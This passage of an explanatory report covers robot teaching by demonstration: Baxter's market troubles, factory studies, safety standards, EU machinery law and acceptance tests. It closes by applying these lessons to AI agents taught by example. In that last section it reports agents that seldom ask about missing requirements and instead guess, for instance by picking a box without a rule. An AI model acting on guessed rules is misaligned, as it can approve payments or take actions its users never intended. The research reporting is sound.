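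Rethink also misjudged what its customers valued. Brooks said in the World Economic Forum's *The robot that learns on the job* (2013) that training should be quick enough to be worthwhile even for a task lasting an hour or two. Paul Maeder, an early investor who sat on Rethink's board, later told ASME that manufacturers rarely moved their production lines and cared little about how fast they could retrain a robot.

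Both could be right about different factories. Suppose it takes half an hour to teach Baxter a job and eight hours to program a conventional robot for it. If the job lasts two hours, the programming takes four times as long as the job. If it lasts four months, which Brooks called amazingly short for a conventional robot, one shift a day adds up to about 700 hours. The 7.5 hours saved are then about 1% of the total, and a robot that works 2% more slowly loses 14 hours.

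Speed matters less where parts can pile up before and after the robot. Brooks described one site where Baxter was 10 to 20% slower than a person, but the finished products went onto a pile, so nobody had to wait for them. Even so, if most of Rethink's customers ran the same jobs for months, they had little use for the company's main selling point. They evidently had not joined the trend towards small batches, which Barekatain and colleagues give as the reason for manufacturers' interest in programming by demonstration.

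### Complaints about intent

There is much less evidence that Baxter misunderstood what people wanted. The closest is in Xconomy's May 2014 interview with Brooks, *Baxter Meets World*. Brooks said some customers were uneasy that the robot was learning, because it meant something nobody had specified and documented was happening on their factory floor. "They don't want it to just fix itself," he said.

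This is a seller's account of his customers, who objected to the robot adjusting its own behaviour at all, even if the adjustment was right. Many insisted on running Baxter from a programmable logic controller, the standard computer for coordinating factory machines, and Rethink added the necessary connections. Design News reports that the Baxter 2.0 software also let users set exact paths by pushing the arm to each waypoint and pressing a button. Both features gave customers more of the explicit control they had with ordinary robots.

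Brooks expected managers to relax once they had 20 Baxters in a shop. Most customers owned one or a handful, so few could test his prediction.

Some failures of intent may also have been mistaken for failures of precision. If the software measures a position from the wrong object, the gripper ends up next to the part, just as it does when the arm is inaccurate. An engineer can distinguish the two by running the program 20 times without moving anything, then shifting the fixture by 50 mm and running it again. If the gripper lands in a different place each time before the shift, the arm is imprecise. If it misses by about 50 mm every time after the shift, the program measures from the wrong object. Rapid-Line blamed precision, which is plausible given the springs, but ASME mentions no test like this. The lack of complaints about intent is therefore weak evidence that such errors were rare.

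### Watching workers teach

*First Application of Robot Teaching in an Existing Industry 4.0 Environment* (Weiss, Huber and colleagues, *Societies*, 2016) presents three case studies of robot teaching in factories. Researchers from Vienna University of Technology and the Austrian company PROFACTOR had factory employees teach an off-the-shelf robot arm by hand and with a touch panel. Five people taught it to tighten screws and five taught it to polish surfaces. All ten were experts in the work, but eight had no experience with industrial robots. The screw-tightening robot then spent three weeks on an assembly line.

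With the touch panel, the workers spent only a third of their time teaching and the rest on other activities, such as finding their way through menus. They also had to keep looking back and forth between the arm, the workpiece and the panel. They tended to prefer guiding the arm by hand, although they found it too bulky for practical use.

This limits how much time a better learning method can save. In a 30-minute session with the panel, about 10 minutes would be teaching. Halving the number of demonstrations would save about 5 minutes, while halving the time spent on everything else would save about 10. A method that resolves ambiguity by making the worker navigate another menu could use up the time it saves.

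On the assembly line, the robot did not adapt to the workers' rhythm, speed or order of steps, so it set the pace for them. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to its lack of sensors and intelligence. Suppose a worker wants the robot to wait until they have put down their screwdriver. Recorded positions cannot include that condition, and a robot without a suitable sensor cannot detect whether it has been met.

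All the workers in the trial feared that such a robot would soon replace them, and three weeks of working with it did not reduce this fear. Most learning methods assume that the teacher wants the robot to succeed. A worker who expects to lose their job to it may have less reason to demonstrate the task carefully or answer its questions.

In *Evaluating a Questionnaire for Contextual Inquiries on Industrial Robot Teaching*, Mirnig, Stadler and colleagues describe visits to five production companies. In a contextual inquiry, the researcher watches people do their normal work and asks them questions, as a student would. The 17 people they observed worked with robots that ground weld seams, spot-welded and painted car bodies, fitted door hinges, and loaded and unloaded machines. In every case, people taught the robot with a handheld panel.

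Almost all respondents complained about the cable connecting the panel to the robot's controller, although none of the 73 prepared questions was about it. When the researchers asked what they would change about the panel, respondents gave short answers. The most common answer was a joystick, which they had already seen on other panels.

The paper mainly evaluates the questionnaire, and it reports no complaints about robots misreading a demonstration. This is unsurprising, since a person who enters each position with a panel leaves the robot little to infer. The answers also suggest that interviews are a poor way to learn whether workers want a robot that asks about their intentions, because people mostly request features they have seen elsewhere. Mirnig and colleagues also warn that people who feel judged are unlikely to share ideas for improvement. When asked whether the panel matched their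 skills, everyone said yes, usually without explanation.

### Realistic parts in 61 assembly studies

Hernandez Moreno, Jansing and colleagues (2023) sought to explain why learning from demonstration had not caught on in repetitive assembly work. In *Obstacles and Opportunities for Learning from Demonstration in Practical Industrial Assembly*, they reviewed 61 studies from 2013 to 2023 in which a person demonstrated an assembly-related task and a physical robot carried it out.

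Only eight papers, covering six scenarios, involved a practical industrial task with realistic objects. Most of the scenarios were electronics tasks, such as fitting a circuit board into a computer mouse or a condenser into a circuit breaker. Another eight papers used objects somewhat related to industry, such as standard plugs or benchmark parts. The other 45 used objects unrelated to industry, including toy parts and generic 3D-printed pieces.

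Some systems performed well with realistic parts. One that assembled power breakers and set-top boxes succeeded in 97 of 100 insertions. Another, which assembled a switch, completed three of four screwing attempts. But the reviewers did not require tests in a working factory, so the settings may not have been realistic.

The studies also tested a narrow range of tasks. Of the 77 skill tests, 36 involved inserting a peg into a hole. Only 13 involved joining parts, for example with screws or glue, and none involved welding, riveting or crimping.

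Most studies tested some form of generalization, but usually the same one:

| What the experiments tested | Number |
|---|---|
| Objects, starting points or goals in new positions | 46 |
| Small errors, such as an inaccurately located hole | 18 |
| Improving the path | 8 |
| Similar or unfamiliar objects | 8 (studies named in the text) |
| A different speed | 2 |
| Improving the order of steps | 2 |

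A successful run with the part in a new position shows that the robot measured its movement relative to the right object. An engineer may have specified that object in advance, so the robot did not necessarily infer it from the demonstrations.

This matters most for the 15 studies that used a single demonstration. According to the review's table, at least nine of them also tested new positions. With only one recording, the choice of frame must have come from a designer, an assumption built into the method, or trial and error afterwards. Any of these can be sensible, but a buyer with a different task needs to know which one a study relied on, because the assumption may not hold for that task.

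An experiment would show that a robot inferred the intended frame only if it gave the robot several candidate frames without marking the right one, then tested it in a layout where those frames lead to different places. Using real factory parts would make the result more relevant to industry but would not replace this test.

Hernandez Moreno and colleagues consider robots' ability to adapt to new positions adequate for industry's current needs. They are more concerned about product variants, such as a housing with a slightly different shape. If a new housing is 5 mm taller, the robot has to keep either the gripper's height above the table or its distance from the top of the housing. Demonstrations with a single housing are consistent with both, so they don't show which one the demonstrator intended.

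Factories also combine demonstrations with explanations when they train people. The review compares robot teaching with a four-step method of instruction that developed from American training programmes in the Second World War. The instructor first prepares the workplace and the learner, then demonstrates the task while explaining the reasons for important details. Next, the learner does the task and explains the key points in their own words, and finally practises it. The instructor's explanation can supply what the demonstration leaves open, and the learner's explanation can reveal a misunderstanding before it causes damage.

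Most of the robot systems in the review received a demonstration but no explanation, and few gave the teacher any sign of what they had learned. A robot that displays its chosen frames, like the one Alexandrova and colleagues built, comes closer to the third step of the human method.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Companies seldom publish their failures. A manufacturer gains little by announcing that it wasted money on a robot, and the seller also has reason to keep quiet. Cox Container, for example, let Rethink film its working Sawyer, whereas a journalist made Rapid-Line's problems public after Rethink had closed. Even then, representatives of two competitors declined to speculate to ASME about why Rethink had failed.

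Selective publication can make a system look much more successful than it is. Suppose 100 factories try a system and it works in 40 of them. If half of the successes become public but only one in twelve failures does, people will hear about 20 successes and 5 failures. The system will appear to work 80% of the time instead of 40%.

Academic studies have a similar problem. Hernandez Moreno and colleagues reviewed only studies in which the robot had successfully reproduced the task, and they required papers published before 2022 to average at least three citations a year. The review's success rates therefore cannot show how often attempts fail. Of the 41 studies that gave a rate over several attempts, seven did not state the number of attempts.

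Misread intentions are probably even less visible than other failures. People may notice them only months after the teaching, and a worker can often fix them by recording the position again. Any factory record may then show only that somebody adjusted the program.

The newer image-trained products have fewer explicit settings to inspect, so their sellers' success stories are even harder to check. The review lists one of them, MIRAI, among the commercial products that assembly factories had not widely adopted by 2023. Before buying such a system, a manufacturer could ask existing users how often they had to stop or reteach the robot, and what had changed in the workcell just before they did.

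## What safety standards and law require

A factory that teaches a robot a new job has to make sure nobody gets hurt while the robot does it. Suppose a worker teaches a cobot by hand to take plastic housings from a bin and put them into a fixture. The cobot has no fence, and another worker refills the bin while it runs. Before production starts, somebody has to assess the risks and take legal responsibility for the result.

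### Who answers for what

The main international standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the application and its cell, as The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains. The arm's maker is therefore responsible for Part 1, and the integrator, the firm that builds the robot, its tool and its surroundings into a working installation, is responsible for Part 2.

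ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that Part 1 does not treat the robot as a complete machine. The arm's maker does not know whether the customer will fit a foam gripper or a screwdriver, or how close people will stand. The same arm can be harmless in one cell and dangerous in another, which is why the 2025 edition uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots".

European law divides the responsibility in a similar way. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, defines machinery as having a specific application. A robot arm without a tool or a job has none, so it normally counts as partly completed machinery. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. Whoever completes the cell is the machine's manufacturer and must declare that it meets the requirements and attach the CE marking. A factory that builds a cell for its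 own use has the same duties.

### From intended use to performance levels

The manufacturer has to carry out a risk assessment, which under the Machinery Regulation has five steps:

1. Set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that people could reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability.
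4. Decide which risks are too high.
5. Reduce those risks, first by changing the design, then by adding protection such as guards, and finally by warning users about what remains.

The first step largely determines how freely workers can teach the robot later. The integrator of the housing cell might define the intended use as moving rounded housings of up to 1 kg, inside a marked space, at up to 500 mm/s, along paths that trained operators may reteach. The risk assessment then has to cover every path within those limits, because nobody knows yet which ones operators will teach. A broader description, such as "any part of up to 1 kg", would give the factory more freedom, but the integrator would also have to design for knife blades.

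Some protection depends on the robot's control system. If a scanner detects an approaching person and the controller stops the arm, the stop is a safety function, because the risk of injury would rise if it failed. Its performance level, or PL, rates how reliably the control system carries it out, from a (lowest) to e (highest). PL d allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, or less than one in 250 years for a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year. The rating applies to the whole chain, from the scanner through the controller to whatever stops the arm.

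The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 prescribed PL d for safety-related control functions in general. As IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains, Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function with its own default level. These are four of them:

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | PL d |
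| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the speed at or below a set limit of no more than 250 mm/s | PL d |

The integrator can depart from a default only after a more thorough risk assessment, which means more paperwork. The 2025 edition has a separate class for robots too weak to cause serious harm, for which PL b is usually enough.

An unfenced cobot usually relies on power and force limiting, which keeps the force and pressure of any contact with a person below set limits. The rules for this method were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, and are now part of ISO 10218. The force limits matter most for broad contact surfaces such as the arm, and the pressure limits for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. The assessment also distinguishes between pushing a person aside and trapping their hand.

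All these levels and limits concern injury. A protective stop rated PL d will almost certainly stop the arm when someone steps too close, but the rating does not measure whether the arm was carrying the part to the right place.

### Teaching and testing modes

Someone teaching a robot may have to stand where it could hit them. ISO 10218-1 therefore has separate requirements for automatic, manual reduced-speed and manual high-speed operation. According to ANSI, workers should select the mode with a switch that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or with another method that restricts access, such as a code.

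Reduced speed means no more than 250 mm/s. Suppose the finished movement is 1.2 m long and takes 1.5 seconds, an average of 800 mm/s. At 250 mm/s it takes nearly five seconds, which gives the worker time to see where the arm is going and stop it. But at 800 mm/s the arm has about ten times as much kinetic energy, so a slow run is a poor guide to how far the arm travels after a stop command or how hard it would hit somebody. The integrator has to check both at production speed.

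The Machinery Regulation adds conditions for work with a guard open or a protective device switched off. The mode selector must disable all other modes, and hazardous movements may happen only under reduced risk and while the operator holds down a control. It must also be impossible to trigger such a movement by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or by accident. That last condition is hard to meet for an arm that people steer by pushing on a force sensor. If a machine cannot meet all the conditions at once, the selector must activate other protective measures that make the area safe to work in.

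Operating modes also limit how a robot can get guidance from a worker. In LIRA, the method by Franzese and colleagues, the arm moves to a doubtful position and waits for someone to push it. Nobody should be inside the fence while a fenced robot is in automatic mode, so the worker would have to stop the robot, switch it to a manual mode and go in. In an unfenced cell, the integrator has to include the push in the intended use. If the absence of a push counts as approval, the risk assessment also has to cover the moment when the arm starts moving again by itself.

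### When somebody reteaches the cobot

Suppose the factory changes the job. In the first case, a worker teaches a new path to a fixture that now stands beside a steel post. The part is the same and the path stays inside the marked space and below 500 mm/s, but the arm now passes 60 mm from the post. The arm would have pushed a stray hand aside on the old path, but here it could trap the hand against the post. Somebody has to reassess the contact there, even though the program stays within every limit in the controller. The easiest remedy is probably to teach a path further from the post.

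In the second case, the path stays the same but the cobot carries sheet-metal brackets instead of rounded housings. Suppose the arm can press with 100 newtons before it stops. Over a flat area of 20 by 20 mm, that force produces a pressure of 0.25 N/mm². Along an edge 20 mm long and 1 mm thick, it produces 5 N/mm², 20 times as much. The robot's force limit doesn't prevent the higher pressure, because the force is the same. The factory has to reassess every likely contact between a bracket and a person, including what happens if the gripper drops one.

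Whether the factory must also repeat the formal conformity assessment depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. All of the following have to be true:

- The change comes after the machine was sold or first used, and the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

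A change to the program can qualify, because the definition covers digital changes as well as physical ones.

| Change to the housing cell | What to reassess | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| New path within the stated limits, with no new place to trap a hand | Whether the path really stays within the limits | No |
| New path close to the post | Trapping at the post | No, if a different path removes the risk |
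| Sharp brackets, in a new gripper that covers their edges | Contact pressure, grip and dropped parts | Probably not |
| Sharp brackets, with a new scanner connected to the safety controller | All of that, plus the scanner's position, the stopping distance and the new function's PL | Yes, unless the manufacturer planned for it |

In the last row, whoever makes the change must perform the new assessment and becomes the legal manufacturer of the modified machine. This applies even to a factory that only meant to teach its robot another part. The factory does not have to repeat tests on other machines in the line that the change does not affect.

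On a literal reading of the definition, putting a plain fixed fence around the brackets isn't a substantial modification, because it doesn't change the safety control system. The factory still needs to assess the risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects the new definitions to require this of anyone who modifies machinery, and an employer's general duty to protect its workers applies in any case.

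### What the Machinery Regulation adds for robots that learn

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Machines that reach the market before then have to meet the old directive. The regulation's original text in the Official Journal gives the date as 14 January, but the EU published a correction five days after publication, and *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), gives the corrected date.

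In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the European Commission gave several reasons for replacing the directive, including doubt about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before selling a product. Several new requirements in the European Union's final text are directly relevant to teaching.

The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. If a worker demonstrates a movement at 700 mm/s in a cell with a 500 mm/s limit, the software may learn the path but must not raise the limit.

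Additional rules apply to machines whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving" and which their makers designed to work more or less autonomously:

- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
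- Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand.

Some methods for resolving ambiguity come close to what the rule about communication requires. An operator would learn more about the reason for a movement from the display by Alexandrova and colleagues, which shows the object each position depends on, than from a flashing light. But the rule appears under ergonomics and applies only where relevant, so it is hard to predict how much detail an authority would expect.

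Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but six categories require an independent assessment by a notified body, an organization that a member state has approved for the purpose. One category is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in, for which the notified body assesses only the learning safety system.

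In the housing cell, the learned movement determines where the part goes, while an ordinary safety controller limits the arm's speed, force and space even if that movement is wrong. Because the learned movement performs no safety function, it does not trigger a compulsory outside assessment. An assessment would be compulsory if a neural network had to recognize people and stop the arm.

### Models that stop learning before delivery

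Most neural networks in machines learn during training and stay fixed afterwards. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is disputed whether such networks count as self-evolving.

Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells help with the regulation, argues that the requirement for outside assessment covers frozen networks because their behaviour still emerged from learning, whenever that learning took place. A network that recognizes people from training images can be just as unpredictable after it is frozen as before. The reasons that EU lawmakers give for outside assessment partly support this reading. They name dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network can have all four.

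The wording better supports the narrow reading, under which a system must be able to keep changing. According to one of the regulation's introductory recitals, the rules on outside assessment should not apply to "software incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can no longer learn. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's lifecycle from an intended evolution of its behaviour, which makes little sense if all the evolution happened before sale. However, the same recital describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and it is debatable whether a trained network is programmed in that sense.

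The narrow reading seems closer to the text, although the broad one seems closer to its purpose. The dispute matters most for networks that a manufacturer builds into its own machine. It matters less for separately sold devices that detect people, because these are also on a second list. Manufacturers may assess products on that list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards (those the EU has officially recognized as a way to meet a law's requirements) that cover all the relevant requirements. If no harmonised standard covers the network, a notified body has to be involved on either reading.

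| System in the cell | Compulsory outside assessment of that system? |
|---|---|
| Learned movement, with an ordinary safety controller | No |
| Frozen network that detects people, sold separately | Yes, unless harmonised standards fully cover it; on the broad reading, always |
| Frozen network that detects people, built into the machine | Yes on the broad reading, no on the narrow one |
| Network that detects people and continues to learn | Yes |

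Programming by demonstration is hard to classify because a skill may stay frozen during production, but customers can retrain it whenever they like. A manufacturer could call each version a fixed program, while an authority could regard the whole product as partially self-evolving. Keeping the learned part out of the safety functions avoids the question of outside assessment, but the rule on the defined task and movement space may still apply. Enforcing the movement space with the ordinary safety controller from the start is therefore sensible.

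The Commission is writing a guide to the regulation. The guide will not be binding, but it might settle the matter in practice. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission released four chapters in November 2026, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI-based safety functions.

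### AI rules and missing standards

Machines with an AI safety component were due to face two sets of requirements, one from the Machinery Regulation and one from the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which removes most of this overlap. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

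The amendment also clarifies which AI counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience, performance or quality control, does not count unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. Software that chooses the tray for a bracket would usually not count, even if it repeatedly chose the wrong tray.

KAN, a German occupational safety body, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change for machinery was presented at short notice and was long contentious. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that the change moves AI in machines away from the AI Act's general rules. EUROGIP in effect replies in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganize the duties, not abolish them, but adds that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes.

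The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without the additional AI requirements for about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028. Its rules on self-evolving machines apply from the start. During this period, manufacturers can also rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, where these exist.

The standards for robots are in transition too. A machine that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The EU gave ISO 10218:2025 this status on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, which expires little more than four months later. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of around 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation. The Commission plans to attach restrictions to standards that do not cover new requirements, such as those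 for AI.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and also to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For the housing cell, that means still following ISO 10218:2025 and separately documenting how the integrator dealt with the learned movement.

American companies use much the same technical rules within a different legal system. The United States adopted the earlier edition of ISO 10218 as the national standard R15.06, and The Robot Report described work on a version based on the 2025 edition. The country has no equivalent of the CE marking for industrial robots. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specific to them and holds employers to general duties, such as guarding machines and keeping the workplace free of recognized hazards. A customer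 may still require compliance with R15.06 in the purchase contract. An American employer that reteaches a cobot faces the same safety questions as a German one, but usually has to answer them without a formal declaration of conformity.

### Safe robots that do the wrong task

Suppose the software learned the housing cell's movement from recordings in which the bin and the fixture never moved relative to each other, and now measures the final position from the bin. If somebody moves the bin, the cobot places every housing next to the fixture. Every safety function still works, keeping the cobot inside the marked space, below the speed limit and within the force limits, and stopping it whenever someone touches it.

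Misplacing a housing probably doesn't break the rule against acting beyond the "defined task". The rule belongs to a section on preventing hazardous situations, and the task is presumably the one the manufacturer defined, such as moving housings of up to 1 kg between the bin and the fixture. A robot that misplaces a housing does that task poorly but hardly acts outside it. The regulation also says that machines should be "fit for their function", but in a sentence about operating them without putting people at risk. An inspector could perhaps use these phrases against a robot that does something entirely different, but a buyer should not rely on them to get parts into the right fixture.

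Some mistakes about the task are also safety hazards. If a robot like Baxter keeps its default stacking limit on a shelf that can hold fewer boxes, the shelf may collapse on somebody. Risk assessors should catch this, because they have to consider what happens when the machine performs the task badly. They have no safety reason to look for a mistake that only produces scrap.

Conversely, a robot can put every housing where the worker wants it and still be unsafe, for instance by swinging past a colleague's face on the way. The factory therefore has to test separately whether the robot is safe and whether it does what the worker meant.

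### Acceptance tests

In an acceptance test, the buyer checks that a machine does the agreed job before taking it over. The purchase contract often sets out the test for a new robot cell. When a worker reteaches the robot a year later, no seller is contractually responsible for the result, so the factory needs its own test.

The simplest test is to run the job many times. If the robot completes 300 cycles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. But this holds only for conditions like those in the test. For example, a robot that measures from the wrong object will pass even 3,000 cycles if nothing is moved.

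Shifting the fixture by 50 mm while the bin stays in place can reveal the mistake in one cycle, and the size of the error suggests what the software got wrong. A miss of 50 mm points to the bin's frame, and one of 25 mm to equal weights for both objects, as in TP-GMM on the bolted bench. For the housing cell, a short series of such tests might look like this:

| What changes | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
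|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for 300 cycles | Every housing sits in the fixture | Loose grip or imprecise arm |
| The fixture moves 50 mm, the bin stays | The housing still goes into the fixture | Position measured from the bin or the base |
| The bin moves 50 mm, the fixture stays | The housing still goes into the fixture | Position measured from the bin |
| The housing is 5 mm taller | Whatever the process engineer has specified | Height measured from the wrong surface |
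| A housing lies upside down in the bin | The robot turns it over, rejects it or stops | No rule about orientation |
| A similar part from another product lies in the bin | The robot leaves it there | Parts chosen by colour or outline alone |

For a robot that learned from camera images, the series also has to cover the factory's different lighting conditions. If the job depends on speed or force, somebody has to measure the result at production speed.

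The middle column is the hardest to fill in, and somebody should do it before seeing what the robot does. Otherwise they may accept any result that looks reasonable. The upside-down housing needs a decision that no correct demonstration could have conveyed, and the taller housing may need one that the worker who taught the robot cannot make. It also helps if someone other than the teacher chooses the layouts, since teachers may try only the one they worked with, as the novices in the study by Alexandrova and colleagues did.

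Every changed layout used in a test must stay within the limits that the integrator assessed, and its first run should be at reduced speed with all safety functions active. The test is meant to detect a wrong coordinate frame, which can send the arm somewhere unexpected.

How much the factory has to retest after reteaching depends on the method. If a worker corrects one waypoint, the others stay as they were, so it is usually enough to test the movements to and from the new one. A new recording for TP-GMM can change the weights of all the frames, so it is worth retesting every layout. Retraining a neural network on brackets may also change how it handles housings, so the factory needs to test both the old and new parts. Retesting is quicker if the factory marks the test positions on the bench and keeps one upside-down housing and one look-alike part in a labelled box beside the cell.

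## What carries over to instructing AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on a computer by choosing actions such as clicking, typing or calling other software. People can also teach agents by example, and these examples leave the same gaps as demonstrations recorded for robots.

Suppose a clerk shows an agent how to process three invoices. All three come from Keller, a paper supplier, and are for 120, 260 and 480 euros. Each time, the clerk enters the details, books the cost to office supplies and approves the payment. The agent then has to handle a fourth invoice alone. It comes from Novak, a repair firm, and is for 2,300 euros.

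The examples fit at least four rules: approve every invoice, approve Keller's invoices, approve invoices under 500 euros, and approve Keller's invoices under 500 euros. Only "approve every invoice" covers the fourth invoice. More small invoices from Keller would not narrow the choice, because all four rules cover them. The 500-euro limit does not appear in the examples, so it might equally be 480 or 5,000 euros.

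An agent that preferred the narrower rule, as Tenenbaum's subjects did, would choose the rule limited to Keller's invoices. But that assumes the clerk picked the invoices at random. If the clerk took the top three from a pile sorted by supplier, they may all be Keller's whatever the rule is.

### Which rule a language model picks

Early experiments suggested that language models relied heavily on what they had learned in training. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on prompts whose examples had randomly chosen answers, and performance barely fell. The examples helped mainly by showing the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect.

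In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the answer equally well, as would happen if every favourable review also ended in an exclamation mark. The models showed clear biases, such as using sentiment rather than punctuation. Adding an instruction could change which feature they used, but strong biases were hard to overcome.

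Such a preference helps when it matches what the teacher wants. A model trained on many bookkeeping texts might infer an approval limit and ignore the day of the week, which would be right in many companies. In a company that approves invoices by contract rather than by amount, the same preference would lead to the wrong rule.

Newer agents can also learn rules that their training would not suggest. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) has 160 tasks, each with three rival rules for the same goal. In one task, the agent has to rewrite messages to customers, and a recording shows a person capitalizing every word, only the first letter, or everything except the first letter, without stating the rule. With recordings, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82% of the computer tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 77%. None of the three models tested without any rule exceeded 8%.

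For 13 of these tasks, the researchers tested the models on both the recorded situation and new cases of the same kind. The four weaker models' average success fell from 85% on the recorded situation to 46% on the new cases, so they had often just repeated the recorded actions. The two strongest models averaged above 85% on both.

Strong agents can therefore recover a rule from a recording designed to reveal it. The clerk's three invoices don't determine a single rule, however good the agent is at inference. Familiarity still matters, since GPT-6 Astra followed all three rival rules in only 38% of the tasks used for that comparison. When labeling problems by difficulty, agents followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even.

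Training examples can also be ambiguous, and documents the model trained on earlier can then determine how it generalizes from them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained one model on documents about ship dispatchers who follow a charter of principles, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained both models on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximized profit 92% of the time.

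The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed its charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model maximized profit 46% of the time. At least in training, a few examples that distinguish two interpretations can evidently outweigh extensive statements of principle.

### Whether agents notice a missing requirement

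*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 computer tasks, each with one complete version and six in which the goal, the context (facts such as which data source to use) or the constraints are vague or missing. It pairs five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and the information it receives. Every combination attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total.

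| What the task description lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Important context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal often stops an agent from finishing a task, but a missing constraint doesn't. The last row is harsh because the benchmark held agents to rules nobody had told them. The agents could have asked but rarely did, doing so in about 9 to 11% of the incomplete tasks with three of the harnesses and in 27% with the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to their questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

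Models differ in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that, in 100 sessions per model with incomplete tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models that asked did so for the first time about halfway through, on average. By then, an invoice agent might already have approved the payment. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), some agents that lacked a sorting rule simply chose a box.

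Asking users questions more often would not be enough. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users put 74 tasks into their own words, often leaving out details. The share of requirements that nine models met fell from 69% to 44%. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted, and making GPT-6 Astra ask a question did not recover the loss. In 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had said but still made a mistake.

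### Recording a workflow for an agent

Two AI companies offer tools that turn a recorded task into a skill. Here, a skill is a set of written instructions for an agent, rather than a robot's predefined action with a fixed set of parameters.

In OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the user performs a task on a Mac, and the company's agent, Codex, drafts a skill that lists the inputs, the steps and how to check the result. OpenAI advises users to say beforehand which inputs might vary, and afterwards to add hidden preferences such as naming conventions and decision points.

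Anthropic introduced a similar feature in July 2026, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026). Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking while recording, because the screen does not show why the user skips a step or how they choose between two options. After the recording, Claude proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving.

Recordings seem to help agents with unfamiliar work. *Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) describes a method that extracts reusable skills from recorded demonstrations. Compared with having no skill, these skills raised four models' average scores by about 5 to 11 points on one benchmark and 3 to 8 on another. These gains do not show how often the method correctly separated what should vary from what should stay fixed.

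### Stating the rule and the reason

Declaring parameters works for a robot because the list is short. A bench holds a handful of objects, and each waypoint uses one frame. The inputs of an office task are also easy to list, but the conditions are not. Whether to approve an invoice may depend on the supplier or the amount, but also on a contract, a delivery note, a dispute or who is on holiday. If each of 10 such facts may or may not matter, there are 1,024 possible combinations of relevant facts. With 20 facts, there are more than a million.

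Listing an input does not specify whether it limits the rule. If the clerk lists the supplier and the amount as inputs and adds nothing else, the skill accepts any supplier and any amount, so it approves every invoice.

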